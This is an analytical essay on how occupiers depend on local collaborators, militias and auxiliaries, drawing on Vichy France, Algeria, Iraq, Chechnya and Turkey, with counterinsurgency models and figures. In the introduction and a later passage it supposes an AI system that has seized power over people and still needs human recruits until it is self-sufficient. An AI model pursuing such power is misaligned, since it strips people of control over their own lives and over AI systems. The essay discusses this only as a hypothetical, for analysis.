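# Collaborators, local militias and auxiliaries as an occupier's weak point, from Vichy France to a hypothetical AI occupier

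## Occupiers, local recruits and the contest for the population

An army that occupies foreign territory seldom has enough soldiers to police it, and few of those soldiers can speak the language or tell one family from another. Occupiers therefore usually recruit local people as officials, policemen, interpreters, informers and fighters. Armed opponents attack these recruits largely because the occupier depends on them, and an occupier can lose its hold on a district when its local helpers flee, stop obeying or change sides. The German occupation of France, the Algerian War and the American war in Iraq each show this dependence in a different form. A hypothetical artificial intelligence that had taken power over people could have a similar weakness if it still needed some of them to work for it.

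Here, an occupier is a power that rules a territory by force without the consent of the people who live there. This definition is wider than the legal one, which makes it more useful for comparing these cases. French law treated Algeria as part of France, and the formal occupation of Iraq ended in June 2004, yet in both places a large army from elsewhere fought people who had never agreed to its presence. An insurgent is anyone in an organised armed movement against the ruling power. The term implies no judgement of the cause, so it covers both the French Resistance of 1940–44 and al-Qaeda in Iraq. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps field manual *Counterinsurgency* (FM 3-24, 2006) defines insurgency as a protracted political and military struggle to weaken the hold of a government, an occupying power or some other authority.

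A collaborator is a local person who knowingly helps the occupier. The word became an accusation in the 1940s and remains one, but it can also be used descriptively, to cover both a town clerk who keeps the ration lists and a man with a rifle.

Auxiliaries are armed collaborators recruited locally to help the occupier's regular forces. Sibylle Scheipers, in *Irregular auxiliaries after 1945*, distinguishes them from regular troops and from proxies, who fight their own war with only indirect support from an outside power. The U.S. Army uses "auxiliaries" differently, for the insurgents' unarmed helpers, who run safe houses and carry messages. A local militia is an armed group of residents that defends or polices its own area on the ruling power's side.

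Militias differ in who starts them. In Guatemala, according to the book chapter *Third Actors and Civilian Agency*, the state set up civil patrols whose members walked their villages at night and did their ordinary work by day. The Kamajors of Sierra Leone began as villagers protecting their own communities, and the government later took them over and made them a full-time force. Men who took up arms on their own initiative to defend their village may be loyal to the country's rulers only as far as that serves the village.

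### Three forms of local help

An occupier gets help most easily from a state that keeps working. The ministries, police and courts keep their files and their habits of obedience, and the occupier passes its demands through them. Vichy France is the standard example. After Germany defeated France in June 1940, a French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain, based in Vichy, stayed in office and collaborated until the Allies and the Free French liberated the country in 1944. The Resistance fought both the Germans and Vichy.

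Where no such state exists, or the occupier does not trust it, the occupier can hire people one by one or village by village and put them under its own officers. France did this in the Algerian War of 1954–62, against the National Liberation Front (FLN), the main Algerian independence movement. The Algerian auxiliaries who served alongside the French army are now often all called harkis, though the harkis were only one group among them. In *Les supplétifs Algériens dans l'armée française pendant la guerre d'Algérie* (1995), the historian Charles-Robert Ageron tried to count the auxiliaries and their desertions, and to find out why they had joined.

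An occupier can also recruit insurgents, who bring weapons, leaders and close knowledge of their former comrades. An American-led coalition invaded Iraq in 2003 and soon faced several insurgencies at once. From 2007, American commanders paid local armed groups to fight al-Qaeda in Iraq. Most of these groups, which the commanders came to call the Sons of Iraq, were Sunni Arab, and many were made up of former insurgents.

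These forms overlap. In Indochina after 1945, as Scheipers recounts, France enlisted the private armies of a criminal network and two religious sects against the communist Viet Minh. In 1949 the new Vietnamese National Army absorbed them, which turned hired fighters into soldiers of a state. The forms still differ in whom the recruits obey. A policeman under Vichy answered to a French minister, whereas a harki answered to the French officer who paid him. A former insurgent may still answer to the commander who brought him over, and the occupier then has to keep that commander content.

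### Why both sides need the population

The usual explanation of why local help matters so much comes from David Galula, a French officer who served in Algeria. He described his experience there in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Pacification in Algeria, 1956-1958*, and generalised from it in *Counterinsurgency Warfare* (1964). A study of Galula from the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute quotes the foreword to FM 3-24, which ranks *Counterinsurgency Warfare* as perhaps the most important single influence on the manual.

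Galula argues that a conventional army wins by taking the enemy's territory and destroying the forces that defend it, but an insurgent holds no territory and refuses to fight for any. Instead, he has people around him who help him or at least do not give him away. Galula's first law, as Warbird Forum transcribes it from his 1964 book, is therefore that the support of the population is as necessary for the counterinsurgent (the side fighting the insurgents) as for the insurgent. This is the core of population-centric counterinsurgency, the doctrine that the population's cooperation decides such wars more than the number of insurgents killed.

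The other laws concern how to get that cooperation. Galula held that a population in which insurgents live divides into a minority that actively backs them, a minority that actively opposes them and a neutral majority; an essay in Small Wars Journal quotes him as claiming this "in any circumstances, whatever the cause". Neither side can win over the majority by addressing it directly. The counterinsurgent has to find the friendly minority, organise it and let it bring the others along, but that minority will not show itself unless it expects the counterinsurgent to win. *Five Rules of Counterinsurgency* (Government Executive, 2007) includes among Galula's principles that people decide their loyalty by asking which side will win and which side threatens them more.

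In this scheme, local recruits are the friendly minority through which the occupier reaches everyone else, and everyone else judges the occupier's chances by what happens to the recruits. Villagers who see their own men on patrol month after month have some reason to think the occupier will last, and those who have just buried two of them have reason to doubt it. The occupier needs recruits to look like it is winning, and looking that way helps it recruit more. Losing recruits can have the opposite effect, which is part of why local support for an occupier can build slowly and then vanish within weeks.

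Insurgents need most people only to keep silent, but they also need some to join them as fighters. Most fighters start out as ordinary followers, according to a U.S. Army manual. Insurgents also need food, hiding places, weapons storage, forged papers, couriers, and warning when a patrol sets out. They can raise money by taxing people in areas they control, though the Army notes that taxing poor supporters brings in little compared with kidnapping, robbery or the drug trade.

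An occupier first needs information, because its soldiers can rarely tell insurgents from the civilians among whom they live. People who have that information will share it only if they believe the occupier can protect them and their families from revenge. The occupier also needs manpower. The U.S. Army rejects the old rule of ten or fifteen soldiers for each insurgent and bases force size on population instead. Most recommendations fall between 20 and 25 security personnel for every 1,000 residents, with 20 often taken as the minimum, though the Army warns that any fixed ratio depends heavily on circumstances. At those ratios, a territory of ten million people would need 200,000 to 250,000 personnel, including local soldiers and police. An occupier that can spare 60,000 of its own troops would have to recruit at least 140,000 people locally or leave places unguarded. Finally, it needs people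 to collect taxes, run the waterworks and staff the offices, work that an insurgent movement can do without for a long time.

The two lists are unequal in the insurgents' favour, because insurgents can succeed by causing disorder anywhere, while a government has to keep some order everywhere. The U.S. Army concludes that 51 per cent of popular support is usually too little for the government, which often needs a solid majority, whereas a passive population may be enough for a well-supported insurgency to take power. Neutral people who tell nobody anything are therefore, in effect, helping the insurgents.

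### Does this fit an occupier?

The word "support" in Galula's doctrine can mislead, because it covers much that has nothing to do with approval. A later Army manual, which Aftergood (2009) quotes in *Tactics in Counterinsurgency*, defines counterinsurgency as an armed struggle for the population's support and then lists fear and violence among the ways of gaining or losing it. The 2014 revision of FM 3-24, as Gawthorpe quotes it, names both control and legitimacy as central issues.

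FM 3-24 is mostly about a local government with foreign helpers rather than an occupier, and it treats armed resistance to foreign rule as an exception to the usual pattern of war within a state. In an interview with *Small Wars Journal*, a writer who has published a book on Galula points out that the doctrine assumes a population that is not hostile from the outset. If most people see the ruler as a "detested foreigner", protecting them does little good, because they may feel safer and still not choose the foreigner's side. Whether most Algerians saw the French this way by 1956 is disputed. The *Small Wars Journal* essay compares Galula with Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist who joined the Algerian cause, and argues that they disagreed most deeply about the motives of the Algerian population.

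If the interviewee is right, an occupier cannot count on a neutral majority drifting towards it as security improves. It can still get help by paying people, frightening them or exploiting existing quarrels, but this help lasts only as long as the wage, the fear or the quarrel does. An occupier with little consent also has a strong reason to display the few supporters it has. According to Scheipers, colonial powers after 1945 valued auxiliaries mainly as a public sign of loyalty among the population, more than for what they did in battle.

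### Metz's objection

All of this supposes that insurgents depend on the people around them. Steven Metz (2007), in *Rethinking Insurgency*, a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, argued that many no longer do, or do so far less. American doctrine had based its picture of the enemy on Mao Zedong's "people's war", in which insurgents build a rival state district by district and draw on its inhabitants for what they need. Later insurgents mostly lost their foreign state sponsors. They turned to crime and to partners they could find over the Internet, and organised as loose networks. Because they relied less on local people for information, money and labour, they had less reason to win them over with services and put their effort into coercion instead.

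Metz's *New Challenges and Old Concepts* extends the point to motive, comparing many recent conflicts to violent markets in which an armed group may care more about income and survival than about taking the capital. It also notes that Galula's lessons come from wars over the end of empire. *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency* (Metz 2024) goes further, arguing that people's war worked only in farming countries with unequal landholding and a government that could not or would not run its hinterland, and that such countries are now rare. Metz writes that the Islamic State was more interested in fear and publicity than in winning support.

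FM 3-24 acknowledges that small, independent urban cells can wage a long terrorist campaign with little or no popular support. It also cites Chechnya, where fighting resumed in 1999 without much popular backing because foreign supporters and warlords had the money to hire a guerrilla army.

Metz's examples, however, concern what insurgents need, and leave out the half of Galula's first law that concerns what the occupier needs. An occupier facing a handful of well-funded bombers has to keep order over the same territory as before, with no more soldiers or interpreters. Metz also accepts that even networked insurgents want people to keep what they know from the regime. A neighbour who talks can still ruin a cell that buys its food and recruits abroad. Metz concedes that such networks survive well but have trouble gathering enough power to replace a state.

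The objection does weaken one part of the doctrine. If insurgents take little from a village, guarding it deprives them of little, and the occupier gains less than Galula promised. An informer there is no less valuable, and may be more so, because there are fewer other traces to follow.

### The recruit as asset and weak point

In Indochina the French chose some of their auxiliaries "more for their roots than for their skills", in the words of Pierre Dabezies, a junior officer whom Scheipers quotes. These men had family and standing in places where the French had neither. They were poor soldiers by regular standards, but the Viet Minh often made them its prime target. Their local ties made them useful to the French, but also made them easy to find and gave the Viet Minh people to threaten or to reach them through. The cases of France, Algeria and Iraq can help explain why the same recruit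 is both an asset and a weak point for the occupier, and under what conditions the weakness outweighs the help.

It is unclear whether any of this would hold for an AI occupier, meaning an AI system, or a group of them, that held power over people against their will. None has existed, so any answer has to be inferred from what human occupiers needed and why. An AI would probably not share some of those needs. It would not lack interpreters, and it might read a country's records better than the clerks who kept them. But it might still need people to repair power lines, work in mines and chip factories, and guard the sites on which it ran, at least until it became what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, able to maintain and multiply itself if every human were gone. Until then it would have recruits who lived among the people it ruled.

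## What local recruits give an occupier

Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service, the senior officials who ran British India, had roughly a thousand members for more than 200 million people. They could not have governed without a great deal of help. In his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, the British historian Ronald Robinson argued that Europeans had supplied only part of what their empires needed, and that chiefs, landlords, merchants, clerks and soldiers from the conquered societies had supplied the rest. Earlier theorists had looked for the causes of empire inside Europe, among its investors, statesmen and generals. In Robinson's account, Europeans could take a territory when they found enough local people to help them, held it while those people cooperated, and had to leave when they ran out of them.

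In Robinson's account, a collaborator has to keep two bargains at once, one with the Europeans, who give him arms, money, trade or protection from his rivals, and one with his own society, which has to go on accepting him as its chief or landlord. He is useful to the Europeans only while his society accepts him. If they demand too much tax or labour through a chief, his people stop obeying him, and he becomes useless to the Europeans as well. If they demand too little, the territory may not be worth holding.

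Later historians have criticised Robinson's theory. In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues allow that it may have been something of a truism, though one that most historians before Robinson had ignored. They object that it deals mainly with elites and high politics, leaving out interpreters, guards and teachers, and that it sorts everyone into colonisers and colonised when many people moved between the two. They prefer "cooperation" to "collaboration" for most cases, while warning that the friendlier word can hide how often colonial governments used violence when people refused. But they agree with Robinson that empires depended on local cooperation, and call it indispensable to making, keeping and ending them.

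In the late nineteenth century, colonial governments began to replace chiefs and other traditional go-betweens with a bureaucracy, and so lost touch with their subjects. Paul MacDonald, a political scientist, argued in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013) that counterinsurgency became harder once empires lost these ties. He wanted to explain a large fall in their success. By Lyall and Wilson's count in *Rage against the Machines* (2009), great powers defeated insurgents in nearly 81 per cent of cases before the First World War and in only 40 per cent afterwards. If MacDonald is right, much of the skill credited to nineteenth-century colonial armies belonged to the local allies who guided them and fought beside them. The American army that entered Iraq in 2003 had few such allies outside the Kurdish north.

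Those allies supplied information, manpower, administration and a claim to legitimacy. The best evidence concerns information.

### The identification problem

Occupiers struggle to tell insurgents from the civilians around them, a difficulty political scientists call the identification problem.

Suppose that 500 insurgents live in a town of 100,000 people. Foreign soldiers sweep the town and arrest anyone who looks suspicious, such as young men without papers, men who run, and men whose surname is on a list. Suppose they are fairly good at this, and arrest 60 per cent of the insurgents and 10 per cent of the other 99,500 people. They then hold 300 insurgents and 9,950 other people, so about 3 per cent of their prisoners are insurgents.

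If local informers choose the suspects instead, they still recognise only 60 per cent of the insurgents, but they wrongly accuse just 0.5 per cent of their neighbours. The soldiers arrest the same 300 insurgents and about 498 other people, so the share of insurgents among the prisoners rises to about 38 per cent.

In general, with $s$ insurgents among $N$ people, a hit rate $t$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of prisoners who are insurgents is

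$$\frac{ts}{ts + f(N-s)}$$

Because $N-s$ is about 200 times as large as $s$ here, the result depends far more on $f$ than on $t$.

| Who picks the suspects | Insurgents flagged | Others flagged | Insurgents seized | Others seized | Insurgents among prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 60% | 10% | 300 | 9,950 | 3% |
| Soldiers who miss no insurgent | 100% | 10% | 500 | 9,950 | 5% |
| Informers | 60% | 0.5% | 300 | 498 | 38% |
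| Informers who miss most insurgents | 30% | 0.5% | 150 | 498 | 23% |

Even if soldiers caught every insurgent in town, barely more than 3 per cent of the people they picked out would be insurgents. Informers who missed most of the insurgents would still achieve a share almost eight times that of ordinary soldiers, because they would raise far fewer false alarms. So the most valuable thing a local person knows is who is harmless. A neighbour can tell a foreign patrol that the stranger at the end of the street is a cousin home for a funeral. Anything else that reduced false alarms as much, including AI surveillance, would be as useful.

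### What wrongful arrests do

The soldiers' sweep wrongly imprisons one resident in ten, so a large share of the town's families have a member in prison. Guards have to hold and interrogators have to question more than 10,000 people to find 300 insurgents. Some of the innocent will not stay neutral. If a little over 3 per cent of those wrongly held join the insurgents afterwards, or have a brother who does, the sweep has created more insurgents than it removed. With the informers, that threshold is 60 per cent.

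The arrests also change an uninvolved person's incentives. Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), distinguishes selective violence, which targets particular people for what they did, from indiscriminate violence against a group. Selective violence gives people a reason to stay out of trouble. If the soldiers repeat their sweep ten times and each is an independent draw, someone who has done nothing has a 65 per cent chance of being arrested at least once, against about 5 per cent if informers choose the suspects. Real mistakes would not be independent, because the same young men would look suspicious each time, and their risk would be higher. Staying neutral gives such a man little safety, and the insurgents may be able to offer him more by warning or hiding him.

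This makes informers look better than they really are. Soldiers arrest the wrong people more or less at random, but an informer may name a creditor or a romantic rival, and Kalyvas collected many cases in which people used an army to settle private quarrels. An occupier that trusts such an informer arrests fewer innocent people, but the ones it does arrest are the informer's personal enemies, and townspeople will know who had a grudge against them.

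Arbitrary violence may also not make an insurgency grow as reliably as the doctrine suggests. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, matched Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it spared. Afterwards, there were 24 per cent fewer insurgent attacks in the shelled villages.

One reply is that the backlash comes late. *Random or Retributive?*, a study of the Chechen wars, found that insurgents responded to random violence against a village only after six months or more. After retributive violence, they waited at least nine months and attacked elsewhere to avoid provoking more violence against their own people. A count of attacks in the same village over the first few months would miss both reactions. Zhukov (2023), who studied Chechnya and 71 countries, found that repression increases opposition at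 low and moderate levels but reduces it at extreme levels.

If Zhukov is right, an occupier without information can quiet a town only by being far more brutal than the soldiers in the example. Violence short of that will probably harm the occupier. The example's mass arrests seem to fall in this harmful middle range, although nobody has worked out where the threshold lies for arrests as opposed to killing.

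### Armies that lost contact

If local contact matters this much, armies that have less of it should do worse. Lyall and Wilson tested this with 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They included only wars that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with 100 or more on each side, and in which the insurgents used hit-and-run attacks and tried to win over some of the civilians. They coded a war as a win for the government if it destroyed the insurgents' organisation or at least conceded nothing, a draw if it met some of their demands, and a loss if it met all or nearly all of them.

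Lyall and Wilson's explanation for the fall in wins starts with how armies got their supplies. Until the First World War most armies foraged. Soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole food, water and fodder from the people around them, and so learned the local languages, who held power and who hated whom. They were often brutal, but they knew whom to target and were good at finding collaborators and raising local forces. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home because a village can't provide them, and it needs many of its soldiers to drive, repair and supply the machines. It therefore meets fewer people and learns less, a condition Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation".

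More mechanised governments, as measured by the number of soldiers per motor vehicle, were more likely to lose to insurgents. Governments were also more likely to lose when the insurgents had outside support, and when they were occupiers themselves. The data only partly supported explanations based on a country's military power or type of regime, and did not support the idea that rough terrain helps insurgents.

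Nobody recorded how much each army knew in the 286 wars, so the data cannot show that information was the reason. To examine that step, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04, the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division and the 101st Airborne Division, which had far fewer vehicles for its size. They call this a plausibility probe, which is about right, because some of the differences between the divisions may come from where they served. The 4th Infantry Division's area included Saddam Hussein's home region around Tikrit, while the 101st was based in Mosul, a more mixed city.

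MacDonald's explanation competes with this one, and the two are hard to separate because armies got their trucks in the same decades in which empires were losing their chiefs and gaining nationalist opponents. On both accounts, the older armies won because they were in close contact with people who could give them information. The accounts differ on whether that contact came from how the armies were supplied or how the empire was governed. The difference matters because an occupier can order soldiers out of their vehicles, but building ties with a district's leading families takes much longer.

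Later work has made the case against machines look weaker. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, reasoned that if mechanised armies know less, mechanisation should affect how many civilians they kill, but found no relation between mechanisation and civilian deaths from 1989 to 2016. Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, concluded that one can learn little from a unit's equipment without knowing how commanders used their troops, since a mechanised unit can patrol on foot.

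### Chechens sweeping Chechen villages

A comparison within one war avoids some of these problems, because the country, the decade and the enemy stay the same. Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, studied sweeps in the second Chechen war, in which troops sealed off a village and searched it for insurgents. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian soldiers carried out some sweeps alone, and pro-Russian Chechens carried out others. Lyall found that insurgents made about 40 per cent fewer attacks after Chechen sweeps than after similar Russian-only ones.

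Lyall's preferred explanation is that Chechen soldiers belonged to the same dense family and village networks as the people they searched, so they could identify insurgents more accurately and make threats that people believed. A Russian conscript who threatens to come back if anyone shelters a rebel may not know who lives in which house, while a Chechen soldier may know the uncle of the man he is threatening. According to Good Authority's *Ethnic identity and insurgent violence*, which summarises the study, the threats also reached insurgents' families.

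A local recruit helps the occupier avoid targeting the wrong people, but he also tells it where to apply the most pressure. Human rights groups documented torture and disappearances by the Russian side throughout this war, so a fall in attacks may reflect fear.

Russian commanders did not assign the sweeps in Lyall's study at random, and they could have sent Chechens to villages that were already calming down. Matching similar villages accounts for differences a researcher can observe, such as earlier attacks, but not for what a commander knew and never wrote down. Some of the Chechen soldiers were also former insurgents, and Lyall notes that this experience may explain part of their advantage. If so, the lesson would be more about recruiting one's enemies than about shared ethnicity. Attacks may also have come later or moved elsewhere, as they did after the retributive violence described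 above. Lyall calls the evidence for a coethnic advantage "tentative".

Some separate evidence from Afghanistan suggests that shared ethnicity affects who is willing to talk. *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* reports a survey experiment with 2,700 people in 100 villages about Guardians of Peace, a campaign by the international forces to recruit informants. Respondents tended to favour cooperating with people of their own ethnic group, and ethnicity also shaped how much retaliation they expected. The effect was strongest among Tajiks. These are attitudes people reported to an interviewer, though, and governments keep real tips secret, so outsiders can't check whether the attitudes lead to actual tips.

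### Why people talk

Lyall's soldiers already have useful information, but more often the occupier needs somebody else to provide it. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011), by Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter, models when people will do so as a contest among three parties. Rebels choose a level of violence, $v$. The government chooses its military effort, $m$, and how much to spend on services such as clinics and roads, $g$. The community then decides how much information to share, $i$, from nothing (0) to everything (1).

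The government's chance of controlling the area is

$$p = h(m)\,i$$

where $h(m)$ rises with military effort but never exceeds 1. The important feature is that the two terms multiply. If nobody talks, $i$ is zero and so is $p$, however many troops the government sends.

The community compares two futures. If the government gains control, people get the services but have to live with a government that they may dislike, at a cost $n$. If the rebels keep control, people go on suffering the violence. They share what they know when

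$$g + v > n$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that communities' dislike of the government, $n$, is spread evenly between 0 and 10. If services are worth 2 and the harm from rebel violence is 3, every community with $n$ below 5 talks to the government, which is half of them. If the rebels raise the harm to 5, 70 per cent talk, so the rebels have a reason to hold back even when they have the weapons to do more. If the government instead raises services to 4, 70 per cent also talk, and the rebels have to be even more careful.

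This model has no local recruits, but they would be fairly easy to add. Fear of revenge is one reason to keep quiet, so it can count as part of $n$. A guard who lives in the village and can protect a neighbour who talks lowers $n$, and so may an interpreter from the villagers' own group, if the Afghan survey is a guide. Recruits who know the area also raise $h(m)$, because the government gets more out of each patrol. A recruit who robs his neighbours raises $n$.

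Berman and colleagues tested the model on Iraq by comparing changes in reconstruction spending with changes in violence across districts. Commanders tended to spend more where they expected violence, so a simple comparison would have made the spending look harmful. Allowing for this, they found that spending reduced violence from 2007 onwards. But 2007 was also the year of the surge, in which the United States sent more troops and began paying former insurgents, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reconstruction. The test is also indirect, because it links services to violence without observing whether civilians gave the occupier more information.

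I find the assumption about the community harder to accept than the Iraqi evidence.

In the model, a village is a single person with a single opinion, but real villages contain families who would gain from the government's return and families who would lose everything. An occupier usually recruits from the first group, so its recruits give it one side of a local argument, and the families on the other side know this.

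### Manpower

Guard duty takes many soldiers. Keeping five people on watch in a village around the clock, in eight-hour shifts, takes fifteen, so a thousand villages take 15,000. If each foreign soldier spends one year in the country for every two at home, the army needs 45,000 soldiers to keep those posts filled, not counting drivers and cooks. Local guards already live there and do not rotate out, so the same posts take only 15,000 people.

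Turkey recruited Kurdish villagers against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which took up arms for an independent Kurdish state in the 1980s. The government gave the villagers light weapons and a modest stipend to stand guard, patrol and report what they knew (Peić 2013, *Civilian Defense Forces, Tribal Groups, and Counterinsurgency Outcomes*). These village guards numbered nearly 70,000 by 1990 and freed regular troops for offensive operations. Some of them also ran extortion and drug rackets or killed people for private reasons.

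Peić calls such units civilian defence forces and argues that they offset guerrillas' advantages. Guerrillas move faster than an army, but cheap guards can already be in the village when they arrive. Guerrillas can hide among civilians, but the guards know who belongs there. The insurgents also rely on quiet help from the population, and that help looks less universal when civilians publicly take up the government's weapons. Peić tested the argument on two sets of data covering insurgencies that ended between 1945 and 2006. Governments that used civilian defence forces were 53 per cent more likely to win. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a one-in-three chance of victory to roughly one in two.

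This is a big effect for something a government can simply decide to do, and Peić asks why every government doesn't do it. The dissertation's answer is that governments fear the armed civilians will go over to the rebels. In Peić's formal model, a government delegates to a village that may betray it. Villages with a local feud are safer partners because the weapons give them an edge over their rivals, which they would lose by disobeying. Peić used tribal population as a stand-in for feuds in 100 provinces in Turkey and the Philippines, and found that areas with large tribal populations tended to have twice as many civilian guards as areas with none.

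This second finding makes the first harder to interpret. If governments arm villagers mainly where they trust them, the wars with civilian defence forces may have been easier from the start, with weaker rebels and friendlier villages. Peić examines this possibility, including the timing of deployment, but trust is hard to measure in a cross-national data set. Governments also usually take other measures at the same time. Turkey cleared hundreds of thousands of Kurdish peasants out of their homes, created mobile units to chase guerrillas, and in 1999 captured the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan. The PKK returned to war in 2004, so whether Turkey's campaign counts as a victory depends on the end date used.

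Most of these governments weren't occupiers, either. Turkey was recruiting its own citizens in a region it had ruled for decades, and many of them expected it to stay. A foreign army that everyone expects to leave is a less attractive employer, so the 53 per cent figure probably overstates what an occupier would get. Peić does report that others have reached similar conclusions using different methods. A 2010 review by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki judged from qualitative evidence that such forces were generally effective, especially when they were part-time volunteers, and Felter found that local units in the Philippines had fought rebels effectively.

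### Administration

Soldiers can hold a crossroads without knowing who owns the fields around it, but an occupier has to know this to tax them. Go-betweens gave European empires the knowledge of revenue systems and local politics they needed to extract money. Bührer and colleagues note that existing local institutions shaped colonial rule most in its early phase, when Europeans were tiny minorities, and especially where those institutions were good at producing revenue, tax or labour.

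When the British first sent representatives to Hyderabad, a formally independent state in southern India, in the late eighteenth century, they had to accept local terms. The court saw them as possible clients or at best as auxiliaries. They had to follow Indo-Persian diplomatic custom, and the ruler, the Nizam, would cooperate only if they supplied troops that he could use against his Indian enemies. It was not obvious which side had recruited the other. The balance shifted toward the British as their power grew, but the early bargain shows that someone who controls a working administration can demand a lot in return for cooperating.

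No figure comparable to Lyall's 40 per cent exists for clerks. Historians have case studies, but nobody has compared matched towns with and without a cooperative tax office. The cases suggest that administrative help is partly a form of information. A land register or a list of ration cards records who lives where, and soldiers at a checkpoint can use it to tell residents from strangers. Galula's method for a newly occupied village included an early census for this reason. The clerk who compiles such a list may do more to reduce false arrests than a company of infantry.

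### A claim to legitimacy

Local recruits also let an occupier claim that people want it there. European governments collected testimonials of consent from representatives of the societies they ruled, and used them to persuade those societies, rival empires and their own governments at home. Bührer and colleagues add that officials frequently obtained these testimonials by coercion. The auxiliaries Scheipers describes, whom colonial armies valued more for display than for fighting, served the same purpose. Peić likewise attributes propaganda value to civilian defence forces.

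How convincing the claim is depends on the audience. A parliament thousands of miles away may take a photograph of a loyal chief at face value, but the chief's neighbours know whether he had a choice and what he was paid. If they think he serves because soldiers would otherwise burn his village, they will see his service as evidence of the soldiers' power, not of his support. His service can persuade them only if he was free to refuse, and the occupier can't easily give him that freedom without risking a refusal. Robinson's two bargains matter here as well, because the occupier relies on the chief's standing, which falls each time his people see him collect another tax.

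Some recruits had few illusions about the occupiers they served. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal emperors and the rulers of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. Yet he described how the East India Company's corruption and misrule were draining Bengal of its wealth, and he was convinced that the British would never understand Indian customs or principles of government. The historian Christopher Bayly called men like him "uneasy collaborators".

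## Vichy France: ruling through an existing state and police

In June 1940 Germany had defeated France, a country of about 40 million people, and wanted to free most of its army for the war against Britain. In Poland the previous autumn, it had abolished the state and sent in its own governors. In France it signed an armistice with a government that was willing to stay in office. This gave Germany, through a single government, the services that colonial empires had obtained from many separate chiefs.

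The armistice obliged French officials in the occupied area to follow the German commander's regulations. It also divided the country. According to Chemins de mémoire, the French government's remembrance website, the demarcation line ran from the Spanish border north to Loches and then east through Vierzon and Moulins to the Swiss border near Gex. The Germans held everything north and west of the line, a little over half the territory, including the whole Atlantic coast and the main industrial regions. They kept no garrisons south of it, in the area known as the free zone, until November 1942. Pétain's government sat in the free zone, but its prefects (the state's senior officials in each department) and police worked on both sides of the line. French law also applied in the north wherever it did not conflict with a German order.

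The Vichy government also paid Germany between 300 and 500 million francs a day for the occupation, according to a book extract from the University of Chicago Press. French tax officials raised the money, so Germany needed no tax collectors of its own. The Germans imposed an exchange rate that overvalued the mark, so their money bought more in French shops.

### German and French police

Historians usually put the German police in the occupied zone in mid-1942 at under 3,000 men. France had about 100,000 police and gendarmes, some 30,000 of them in and around Paris. The German military administration had at most a few thousand officials, who mainly supervised. In a department, German officials read the prefect's reports, passed on demands and objected to appointments they disliked, while the prefect's staff did the work. Werner Best, who ran much of this system, called it "supervisory administration"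 and thought it a good model for German rule elsewhere.

Germany had several hundred thousand soldiers in France at times, but most were guarding the coast or recovering between campaigns. They could seal off a district or shoot hostages, but few could have found a particular family in a Paris apartment block.

Under the U.S. Army's ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents, an occupier of France would have needed 800,000. France had about 2.5 police per 1,000, an ordinary peacetime figure. That was enough for two years because hardly anyone was shooting at the police and most people kept obeying French officials as they had before the war. The ratio assumes an insurgency, which an occupier that takes over a working state may not face at first.

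According to Bowles's (2005) review of the historian Simon Kitson's book on Vichy's counter-espionage, Germany wanted to pacify France with as few military resources as possible and concentrate on Britain and the Soviet Union. For that it needed a French state too weak to influence the war but strong enough to suppress dissent and protect Germany's extraction of French goods.

### The round-up of July 1942

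The arrest of Jews in Paris on 16 and 17 July 1942 shows what the Germans could do through the French state and police. In the autumn of 1940 they had ordered a census of Jews in the occupied zone. French police stations took about 150,000 declarations in the Paris region. André Tulard, an official at the Paris police headquarters, turned them into a card index searchable by name, street, nationality or occupation.

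In early July 1942 Carl Oberg, the SS general in charge of the German police in France, negotiated with René Bousquet, the head of Vichy's police. The Germans wanted to deport tens of thousands of Jews, including French citizens. Bousquet offered to have the French police arrest foreign and stateless Jews in both zones, and the Germans accepted this for the time being. Pierre Laval, who headed Pétain's government, then proposed deporting the children too, although the Germans had not yet asked for anyone under sixteen.

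Tulard's staff pulled about 27,000 cards. Before dawn on 16 July some 4,500 French policemen set out in small teams, each with a few cards giving names and addresses. By the following evening they had arrested 13,152 people, more than 4,000 of them children. The police took single people and childless couples to a camp at Drancy, just outside Paris, and held families for days in a cycling stadium, the Vélodrome d'Hiver, with little food and hardly any water. They moved the families to camps south of Paris, where gendarmes separated most of the children from their parents. Trains took the parents to Auschwitz first and the children some weeks later.

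The French arrest teams alone outnumbered all the German police in the occupied zone. Oberg would have had to pull the German police out of every other town to carry out the same operation, and they would still have needed Tulard's index to know which addresses to visit. In the next month French police also arrested about 10,000 foreign Jews in the free zone, where Germany had no troops, and handed them over.

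The arrests fell well short of the number of cards, partly because some policemen had warned people and Jewish organisations had spread rumours of the plan. Many men hid but left their wives and children at home, since earlier round-ups had taken only men. An occupier that acts through local police depends on each of them to keep its plans secret. Enough policemen did so, and enough of the others still obeyed orders, that about 42,000 Jews left France on deportation trains in 1942 alone. About 76,000 were deported during the whole war, and about 2,500 returned.

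### Why the French government took part

After the war, Vichy's defenders said that it had shielded the French from something worse. The historian Robert Aron gave the argument its best-known form in 1954, with de Gaulle as France's sword and Pétain as its shield. According to Books & Ideas (2026), the American historian Robert Paxton refuted this with evidence from the German archives, which showed that Vichy had chosen to collaborate. Laval's offer of the children fits Paxton's account much better than Aron's.

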